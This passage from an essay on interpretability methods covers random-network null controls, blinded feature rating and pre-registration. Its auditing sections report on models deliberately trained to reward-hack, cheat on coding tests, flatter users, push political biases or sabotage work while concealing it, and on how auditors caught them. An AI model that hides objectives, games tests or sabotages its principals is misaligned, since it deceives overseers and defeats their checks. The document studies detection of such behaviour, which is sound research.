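where $k$ is the number of random networks that did at least as well as the real one. If three of 100 random networks did as well, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold, since 1/21 is just below it.

The paper first reproduces the salmon result with 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT with random weights. Some patterns in the activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, but not after correcting for the number of tests. A probe trained on the same activations also did better than guessing, which multiple testing doesn't explain.

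A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still gives each word its own arbitrary pattern of activations. The probe can learn, for example, that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the real BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although BERT's advantage grew in the later layers. Beating chance is therefore poor evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though these results don't rule it out.

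When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. The third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. Here the random networks kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance. So the later layers had learned some geography, but a researcher who compared them only with guessing would also have credited them with information already in the embeddings.

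Null controls differ in what they test. Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, randomising one block tests whether that block mattered, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would fit arbitrary labels. Some controls are easier to beat than others, so a researcher's prior theory can affect which one they choose. The paper's framework can't prevent this, but it requires researchers to report their choice.

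The paper calls this kind of test "a low bar", because an explanation can beat every random network and still have rivals that fit equally well. It therefore also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. In its example, units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers only check whether a circuit reproduces the normal output, "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all fit perfectly. They can tell the three apart by setting each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0. The output becomes 1 both times, which fits only "both do it".

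### Labels for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a null control to automated feature labels. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
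- a model in which random numbers replaced all the weights, including the embeddings, with the same mean and variance as each original set of weights
- a model randomised in the same way, but with the trained embeddings kept (along with the weights that turn activations back into words)
- the model as it was before training started
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice.

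They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

The trained and random networks had similar scores, and only the version with noise as input fell to the level of guessing. Heap and colleagues show the overall scores only as curves, but for the largest model they also list 16 randomly sampled features per version. The table gives their average scores.

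| Version of Pythia 6.9B | Label score | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With so few features, the small differences between the first four scores mean nothing. The last column does separate the trained network from the random ones. It measures the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens,

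$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's activation in its strongest examples. Entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more of them.

In the trained network, entropy rose from an average of 0.14 in the earlier half of the sampled layers to 0.52 in the later half, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the fully randomised network, it stayed low. But label scores in the later layers averaged 0.79 for the trained network and 0.88 for the random one, so someone choosing between them by label score would have picked the random network.

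Noise has the highest entropy, so entropy alone doesn't measure a feature's quality. Unlike the random networks, the trained network had some features with both high entropy and accurate labels. One was active on parts of many surnames, and its label scored 0.90. In the random networks, features that were active on more tokens tended to have worse labels.

The usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations also did not clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones. The results held for several dictionary sizes and with more training text, but all the networks came from one model family, and a single model wrote all the labels.

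### Why random networks have features to label

One feature in the fully randomised network was active on the word "vegetables". Its label correctly described this and scored 0.96. Each token enters the network as a fixed list of arbitrary numbers, and the network does the same calculation on them every time. The activations at "vegetables" are therefore similar across texts, and an autoencoder can find a direction for them. Giving each token different numbers every time it appeared removed this consistency, and the label scores fell to chance. This is strong evidence that the labels depended on structure in the text, which the random weights had preserved.

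A simplified calculation shows how it can survive. Suppose an activation $x$ is a mixture of a few active items from a long list $z$, so that $x = Dz$ plus a little noise. A random layer without ReLU multiplies this by a matrix $W$ and gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + \text{noise}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few items in $z$ are active, so we can still use an autoencoder to look for them. In small experiments with ReLU, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make their input look more like a mixture of a few items. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

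The dead salmon is therefore an imperfect analogy for the random transformer, because the salmon had no reaction to the photographs, while the network does respond to "vegetables" differently from other words. The label is wrong only if we take it as evidence of something the network learned.

The version with noise as input is closer to the salmon, and Llama wrote labels for it too. One label, "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", sounds reasonable but scored 0.53. Llama had assigned a meaning where there was none, but the low score exposed the mistake. Scoring helped less with a feature in the fully randomised network that Llama described as nouns including "core, literature, meals, and fog". Llama added that these seemed to represent fundamental aspects, written works, food and the weather. The label scored 0.92, perhaps because it listed the words and the added interpretations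 did little to lower the score.

### What the scores were meant to show

One reply is that random networks have simpler features, and that label scores were never meant to prove that a network uses a mechanism. Heap and colleagues largely agree. An early version of their paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version says that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that high average label scores can't show that they do.

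The reply is right that a score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, whether the feature comes from training or from the text. But researchers also use average scores to argue that an autoencoder has found a model's real features, and the reply doesn't answer the study's objection to that argument. The study casts much less doubt on a single abstract label. A random network easily produces a feature for one word, but the study gives no reason to think it would produce one for errors in code across several programming languages, like the one Templeton and colleagues tested.

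Researchers have since randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values while training the rest of it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The result is less damaging than these scores suggest, because the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, so training could still supply up to 36% of each one's squared length. When the team instead fixed at random which activation patterns each feature responded to, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. The model was also trained, so even random directions could pick up concepts that it had learned.

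Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features an autoencoder recovered. In their more realistic setting, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

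Other measures may do better than label scores. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features did not reappear when researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Such stability is only a partial test, though, because Paulo and Belrose found that many features of trained models don't reappear either.

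Some methods pass the null control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's individual activations without training an autoencoder. Of the 175 features it tested for, it found none in untrained Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in an untrained Mistral model. A search without chosen targets found one candidate in 600 across the three models, a meaningless group of tokens that included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

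### Wrong labels that pass

A null control can expose a method or reader that finds meaning anywhere, but not one that finds the wrong meaning in a trained network. Li and colleagues ran such a control in their Othello study, and it correctly showed that the network had learned about the board. It did not reveal that "mine" and "yours" would describe how the network encoded the board better than "black" and "white".

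The "deception" features would probably pass this test too. An untrained Llama can't answer a question about consciousness, so steering it could not reproduce Berg and colleagues' result. That would show that the effect depends on training, but the effect would also depend on training if the features governed the assistant's script.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect the trace that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. The researchers could still detect the trace when they replaced the autoencoder with random directions, so they did not present the result as a finding about autoencoder features. They also named the features that changed most, but acknowledged that this control could not confirm that the names were correct.

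Researchers can test human readers in the same way, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with their sets of random sentences. Features from a network given noise as input would suit this test better than features from a random transformer, where a reader who labels a feature "vegetables" is right. The test works only if the reader doesn't know which features come from noise. It measures only one part of the personal equation, because a reader who never labels noise might still call every feature for polite evasion "deception".

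## Blinded readers: rated features and a hidden training objective

A reader who never finds meaning in noise can still favour one set of features over another, especially after spending a year on the method that produced them. Medical and forensic researchers guard against this bias by hiding what the assessor doesn't need to know. Several interpretability teams have done the same, and a few have set a harder test by planting something in a model and asking readers to find it.

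### Rating features without knowing their source

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features are easier to interpret than a network's neurons. They used a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and an autoencoder with 4,096 features. They trusted human judgement at least as much as any automatic measure, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons for interpretability. The paper calls Jermyn "blinded", which presumably means that Jermyn did not know whether each item was a feature or a neuron.

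Jermyn had helped to write the rubric. The rater forms an interpretation of the item and then awards points.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| How well do the most active tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| How well do the words that the item makes more likely fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some of those words don't fit, are the effects on them clearly weaker? | 0 or 1 |
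| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the third question make the fourth irrelevant. The team thought its earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, so it divided each item's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored each interval separately, which was slow, so the total was only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

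The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't guess what it represented. A few generous ratings can't produce a gap that wide. But with only one rater, we can't know how much another person's scores would have differed, and Jermyn may sometimes have been able to tell neurons from features despite the blinding. The paper describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An expert who sees such a mixture will suspect a neuron. That neuron still deserves its low score, but the same suspicion could affect closer calls. The team could have checked the blinding by asking Jermyn to guess whether each item was a feature or a neuron and comparing the guesses with chance.

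Features also did better than neurons in a separate test using Anthropic's model Claude, though the gap was smaller. Claude judged whether a feature or neuron makes a given word more likely, using a written label for it. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Comparing two kinds of autoencoder is harder, because the difference is likely to be small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a design that separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia 2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which type of autoencoder, layer or part of the network each came from. However, the Gemma raters judged the features from attention layers separately, so they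 knew where those came from.

Raters wrote an explanation of each feature if they could find one, then marked the feature as interpretable (2), maybe (1) or not (0). The researchers paired each gated feature with an ordinary one that the same person had rated, from the same model, layer and part of the network. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. The researchers concluded that gated features were at least comparable to ordinary ones, but couldn't say whether they were better. The researchers tested only for an improvement, and testing for a difference in either direction would have roughly doubled the p-value.

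Blinding mattered a great deal here because a small bias could have changed the paper's conclusion. With 171 pairs, if hope had led a rater to score just ten gated features one step higher, the difference would have risen from 0.13 to about 0.19. By a rough calculation, the p-value would then have fallen to about 0.01, and the paper could have claimed that the gated autoencoder was more interpretable.

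More recent studies have used AI raters as well as people. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two AI judges rated 25 features from each of three autoencoders, which were identified to them only by anonymous codes. The researchers matched the three sets for how often their features were active, since a rare feature might be easier or harder to name. The judges found a concept for all 25 features from the ordinary autoencoder, 24 from a compressed version and 21 from a much more compressed one. The paper reports the last result as a drawback of its own method.

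*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared three ways of generating pictures that show what a feature in an image model responds to. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four pictures for each of 100 random features, without the names of the methods. They described what the pictures shared and rated how clear it was. Every group of raters scored the paper's own method highest, and the paper also measured how similar the raters' descriptions were. But a method that draws cleaner pictures could score well on both measures without being more faithful to the feature. Raters may also recognize an unnamed method by its visual style.

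### What the raters still bring

In all these studies, blinding hid which method had produced an item, but raters still brought their own idea of a good feature. Jermyn's rubric gives higher scores to features with a confident and specific interpretation, so it favours those that stand for one familiar concept. A feature that reflects a combination people have no word for will score badly, however important it is.

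The raters of gated and ordinary features also judged mainly whether they could explain the strongest examples. Even if they were impartial between the two methods, they could have overrated how interpretable both sets were, for the reasons the apologies example showed. In both studies, the person who wrote an interpretation then judged how well it fit.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) gives some direct evidence that raters prefer their own ideas. Its 15 annotators first wrote their own explanation of an image classifier's decision, then rated explanations that listed the concepts the classifier had used. They tended to prefer explanations that resembled their own. This preference isn't necessarily bias, since an explanation could match an annotator's because both were right. Hiding the name of the method would not change the preference, whatever its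 cause.

A rater who reads a label before the snippets may also be too ready to accept it. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw an image classifier's predictions with visual explanations tended to believe the predictions, including the wrong ones.

One way around this is to spare raters from deciding what counts as interpretable. Oikarinen and colleagues asked them only whether a concept was present in an image, then used the answers and the neuron's activations to calculate how well the label fitted. With two raters per image and 90 images per neuron, the team tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $720.

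### Why agreement can't replace an answer

Researchers often report agreement between raters as evidence that their judgements are sound. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of an AI agent's interpretations of 40 features. Neither could see the other's ratings or the agent's automatic scores. They gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 37 of the 40 features, and their agreement score was 0.826 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

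This shows that "plausible" meant much the same thing to both raters. But both had experience of research on sparse autoencoders, so they probably had similar expectations about what features are like. As in Cattell's argument, an error that both raters share would not show up as disagreement, and only checking against a known answer can expose it. For example, if two raters both label 30 features for polite evasion as "deception" and label another 70 features correctly, they agree on all 100 but are wrong about 30.

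The simplest test with a known answer can be run without labeling the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed readers five snippets, four that activated a feature and one intruder that didn't, and asked them to find the intruder. Across 56 features from a small language model, readers found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the snippets came from the top of the activation range. Readers scored above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

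The readers were the authors. Wanting the features to be interpretable doesn't help anyone find the intruder, so this matters much less here than in a study of ratings, where it would be a serious weakness. The procedure also drew the intruders at random from texts that activate other features, so the authors' preferences didn't affect which ones were used.

The test shows that a reader has picked up a real pattern, but it doesn't show which pattern. In the apologies example, a reader who thinks the feature is about apologies and a reader who thinks it is about polite language would both usually find the intruder among the feature's strongest examples.

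### Finding a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the *auditing game* to test whether researchers can reach a correct description without knowing what to look for. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other people try to find it. Here the flaw was a *reward-hacking* objective, meaning that the model aimed at whatever would score well in training, which can differ from what people want. The team also trained the model not to admit this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four blinded human teams found the objective.

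That result is impressive because the search was open-ended and nobody could succeed by agreeing with a colleague. But the sample is small. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The experiment is also hard to extend, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. It could talk to the model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

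Fixation is a kind of personal equation, but it comes from the first evidence an agent happens to see, not from a theory it started with. Different runs fixate on different ideas, so pooling the runs helps, as Cattell's argument predicts. Pooling wouldn't correct a mistake that every copy of the model makes.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this one game to develop the agent, so the result may not hold for other models.

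### What interpretability added in later audits

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a much wider range of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour each time. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

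The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which generated varied prompts automatically, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. Tools that analyse the model's internals helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse.

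The tools had some clear successes that the averages don't show. One model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs through ordinary conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in eight runs. Other tools did better, with success in up to 15 runs.

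In another case, the labels were relevant, but the agent couldn't use them to reach the right conclusion. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for input and output formats in competitive programming, and the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

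Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that steered the models towards honesty, using a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. So steering a model towards "honesty" can make its reports about itself less accurate. This bears on the experiment in which Berg and colleagues suppressed "deception" features in Llama 3.3 70B, though they steered with autoencoder features, which may work differently. Sheshadri and colleagues could recognise false confessions because they knew which behaviours had been planted, but nobody has a comparable way to check a model's claim to be conscious.

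*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that the value of interpretability tools depends on what is hidden in the model. It audited 163 models with planted biases in medical decisions. All three interpretability tools helped uncover biases about race, but one of them, steering, made biases about age harder to uncover.

Even with an answer key, someone has to judge whether "flatters people" matches "agrees with users when they are wrong", and an agent with ten guesses can risk a few vague ones. *Pando* (2026) avoids this by planting exact rules in its models, which make yes-or-no decisions from ten named pieces of information. An agent has to predict the decisions on new cases. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so no one has to compare descriptions.

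Answer keys can also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama had quirks of its own before they changed it, so an agent could discover a real problem and get no credit. More importantly, researchers plant these behaviours with brief, narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours also help find natural ones. Success in these games is therefore good evidence that readers can find something unexpected, but poor evidence of how often they are right in ordinary research.

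Players also usually know that there is something to find. An auditor who suspects every model will never miss a bad one, so a fair test must include models with nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two such models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Within two hours, a human auditor working from an automated agent's reports had classified all five correctly. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten for someone who knew there were three saboteurs. Although the evidence came from the models' behaviour rather than their activations, and the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide, the same design would work for features.

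### A blinded labelling procedure

Suppose a team believes that four features represent a model's own deception. It could test this with three people who each have only part of the information.

1. An organiser mixes the four features with eight decoys on nearby subjects, such as fiction about liars, stage magic, refusals and privacy. The organiser also adds two packets of snippets from a network given noise.
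2. The organiser draws snippets at random from each feature's whole activation range, puts half of them in a packet with a code number and keeps the other half back.
3. A labeller who hasn't heard the hypothesis writes a label for each packet, or "no pattern".
4. A matcher receives each label with unused snippets from five of the features. Only one of the five is the feature the label came from, and the matcher has to pick it.
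5. The matcher then learns the hypothesis, reads the twelve labels without their snippets and picks the four that fit it best.
6. The organiser opens the key and counts the correct answers.

The decoys have to be close in subject. If the other eight features were about Korean text and tax law, even a poor label would be easy to match, and anyone could guess which four the team cared about. The random draw is important too, because the organiser knows which features the team expects to be about deception and could otherwise choose the snippets that mention lying.

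Here is one possible result.

| Test | Expected from guessing | Result | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels matched to the right feature | 2.4 of 12 | 9 of 12 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| The team's features among the four picked | 1.3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 41% |

The labels are good, since a stranger can use them to recognise the features. But the hypothesis has done badly, because the labeller's descriptions of the team's four features are hardly more about deception than those of the decoys. Perhaps the four labels were "characters who lie", "hiding information", "statements of inability" and "legal disclaimers". The team might have called all four "deception", and its members might well have agreed with one another.

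Random guessing would pick all four only once in 495 attempts, but it would pick three or more about 7% of the time, so a team that expects a partial success should use more features. The noise packets provide a separate check. If the labeller confidently describes them as "formal tone", the other labels deserve less trust.

Researchers already use parts of this procedure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) tests a feature's description by ranking it against four descriptions from other features, so guessing gives an average rank of 3. *HIVE* removed class names from its tasks so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about the classes.

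One objection to blinding is that a labeller who isn't thinking about deception may miss it, just as the agent in *AuditBench* saw features for programming contests and didn't think of cheating. As Jung's point about the mote and the beam suggests, the person with the theory may be the one who can see. The matcher's second task partly addresses this, because by then the matcher knows the hypothesis and can recognise deception under another name. If the team still believes the labeller missed something, its members can take the matching test themselves using their own labels, and their knowledge should give them a better score.

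The procedure also can't test whether the features do anything in the model, which would still take an intervention.

### Telling some readers and not others

None of this measures how much an expectation changes what people see. To measure that, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group of readers what to expect and not tell the rest. No published study appears to have done this for feature labels or circuit explanations.

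The nearest study is an experiment on image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Some of the models were sound, while others relied on a *spurious signal*, such as a tag or a stripe that happened to go with one breed in the training images. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals and did not tell the rest. Participants also saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

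| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Map of important pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants rejected the flawed model only when they knew what to look for and had scores for named concepts. Knowing about spurious signals may have helped them see the flaw, or it may only have made them more suspicious of both models. Among participants given the same explanation, those who knew rated both models one point lower than those who didn't, so the gap between the sound model and the flawed one was one point in both groups. These ratings are medians on a five-point scale, which are too coarse to settle the question.

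Research on text labelling gives a more reassuring hint. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) gave some annotators a suggested label for each tweet. They accepted around 70% of the suggestions, and the rate barely changed between rounds, so they didn't simply learn to trust the suggestions. However, the acceptance rate can't distinguish suggestions that persuaded annotators from labels they would have chosen anyway.

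*AuditBench* contains something close to this experiment, with an AI agent as the reader. In some runs the agent could read summaries of earlier test conversations with the model, most of which were about dramatic situations such as sabotage. Agents that read them asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. With the summaries, the agent recognised models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For models that care strongly about animals, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. The summaries contained real evidence as well as suggestions, so this isn't a clean test of expectation, but it does show that the same information can lead an investigator towards one finding and away from another.

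A clean test with human readers would be fairly easy to run. An organiser could assemble 40 packets of snippets by known rules instead of taking them from a network. Twenty would be about deception and 20 about something close to it, such as tact or fiction. Every reader would label all 40, but a random half of the readers would first see one extra sentence: "We think many of these features are related to deception."

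The researchers would then count how many of the 20 real cases and how many of the 20 near misses each reader labels as deception. People who don't know which group each reader is in should do the counting. Suppose the results look like this.

| Readers | Real cases labelled "deception" | Near misses labelled "deception" |
|---|---|---|
| Not told | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Told | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

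The extra sentence helped readers find four more real cases but also led them to make seven more mistakes. A study without near misses would have reported only that the share of real cases found rose from 60% to 80%, and we would have concluded that the expectation had sharpened their reading.

As with Rosenthal and Fode's students, the sample size is the number of readers, not packets. If the standard deviation of readers' false-label rates is 15 percentage points, by a standard rule of thumb the researchers would need about 36 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. They should recruit some readers who work on interpretability and some who don't, because experts might resist the suggestion better or might already expect to find deception.

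## Labels and circuits predicted in advance

A blinded reader judges only the features that a team hands over. The team has already chosen a layer, an autoencoder and a set of prompts, and it can choose again if the labels are disappointing. Pre-registration limits this freedom by having researchers make a dated record of the prediction, the test and the pass mark before they see the data, so that others can tell a prediction from a later explanation.

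*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes HARKing, or "hypothesizing after results are known", the main practice that advance prediction guards against. Researchers notice something interesting, fit a theory to it, and report the theory as if it had come first. They may do this innocently. Suppose a team looks through 200 features and notices that one is active on sarcasm. If the team then writes that it set out to test whether the model represents sarcasm, readers will think the hypothesis passed a test, when it could hardly have failed because the team chose it to fit the feature.

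### How far a circuit moves

To find a circuit, researchers usually run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. They then copy activations from one run into the other, one connection at a time, and keep the connections that change the output most. Researchers have to make many choices even in this simple procedure, and more when they use autoencoders.

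| Choice | One reasonable option | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The middle one | The last one |
| Dictionary size | 16,000 features | 1 million features |
| Prompts | Sentences from a template | Ordinary text |
| Corruption | Swap a name | Add noise to the embeddings |
| Metric | Probability of the right answer | Its lead over a wrong answer |
| Threshold | Keep the top 50 connections | Keep enough to recover 80% of the behaviour |

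With two options for each choice, there are already 64 possible analyses.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such choices matter. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks, and compared any two circuits $A$ and $B$ by their overlap,

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

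which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0.

The researchers kept the method fixed and redrew the prompts at random from the same collection 100 times. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.561. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

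Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. For the chat version of Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections out of 35 distinct ones. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither is preferable on accuracy.

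The results for the other tasks are harder to interpret because the same model's circuits for them disagreed with the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of prompts. A circuit that poor may be unstable simply because the method didn't find the mechanism.

Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual fast approximations, and a connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The approximations increased this variation. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 random draws of the prompts.

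In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) pre-registered a much larger comparison, using GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale combined seven kinds of choice, taking every option from published software. This gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, listing the layers that contribute most and the number of components involved.

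Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement credited the early layers, and the second most common credited the late ones. The choice of metric had the most influence, but holding it constant reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

Part of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers credited in circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the analyses had found some real structure. However, these results come from one small model and one task.

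These results also show a limit of pre-registration. A team that commits to one analysis can't search for the answer it likes, but it still gets only one of many possible answers. Mahale dealt with this by registering the whole grid of analyses.

Researchers' expectations can influence which features they find with sparse autoencoders, even though the training doesn't specify which features to learn. Suppose a team expects a feature for refusals and doesn't find one. It changes the dictionary size or the training text, trains again, and stops once the feature appears. The team's expectation has then acted as informal supervision. The feature may be real, but it had, say, six chances to appear, while a feature nobody expected had one.

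### Fewer positive results in psychology and medicine

Psychologists took up pre-registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with *registered reports*, for which a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish before anyone collects the data. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

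Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar drop in large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers running the later trials had to declare their main outcome in advance.

Vaccaro takes findings like those on registered reports as early evidence that the reform works. That may well be right, but neither comparison isolates the effect of pre-registration, because studies weren't randomly assigned to be registered. Psychologists may choose the registered format for riskier ideas, and many of the registered reports were replications. The journal's promise to publish also removes the incentive to hide a negative result, which is a separate benefit from committing to an analysis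 in advance. In the heart trials, ordinary care improved over the same decades, so later treatments had to do better to show a benefit. A lower rate of positive results also doesn't prove that research improved, since badly designed studies miss real effects too.

Another case shows why readers need to check the pre-registration itself. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had produced new findings with a high replication rate, and credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the paper described its central analysis as pre-registered when it was not. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories without these practices, so it couldn't have shown that they caused the high rate.

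### Four bars for a small transformer

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), McCann tested mechanistic explanations against four numerical pass marks set before the analysis. The main network was a transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads a string of brackets. At each position it identifies the bracket, counts how many are still open, and determines whether the string is valid so far. McCann applied the same pass marks to four other networks that had learned the task from different random starts.

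| What had to match | Pass mark | Main network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Difference below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a near miss | Three passed |
| Weights | Error below 0.001 | 0, passed | 0.26 to 0.30, all failed |
| Effects of replacing a component's activation | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
| Effects of removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed | Same measurement as the row above |

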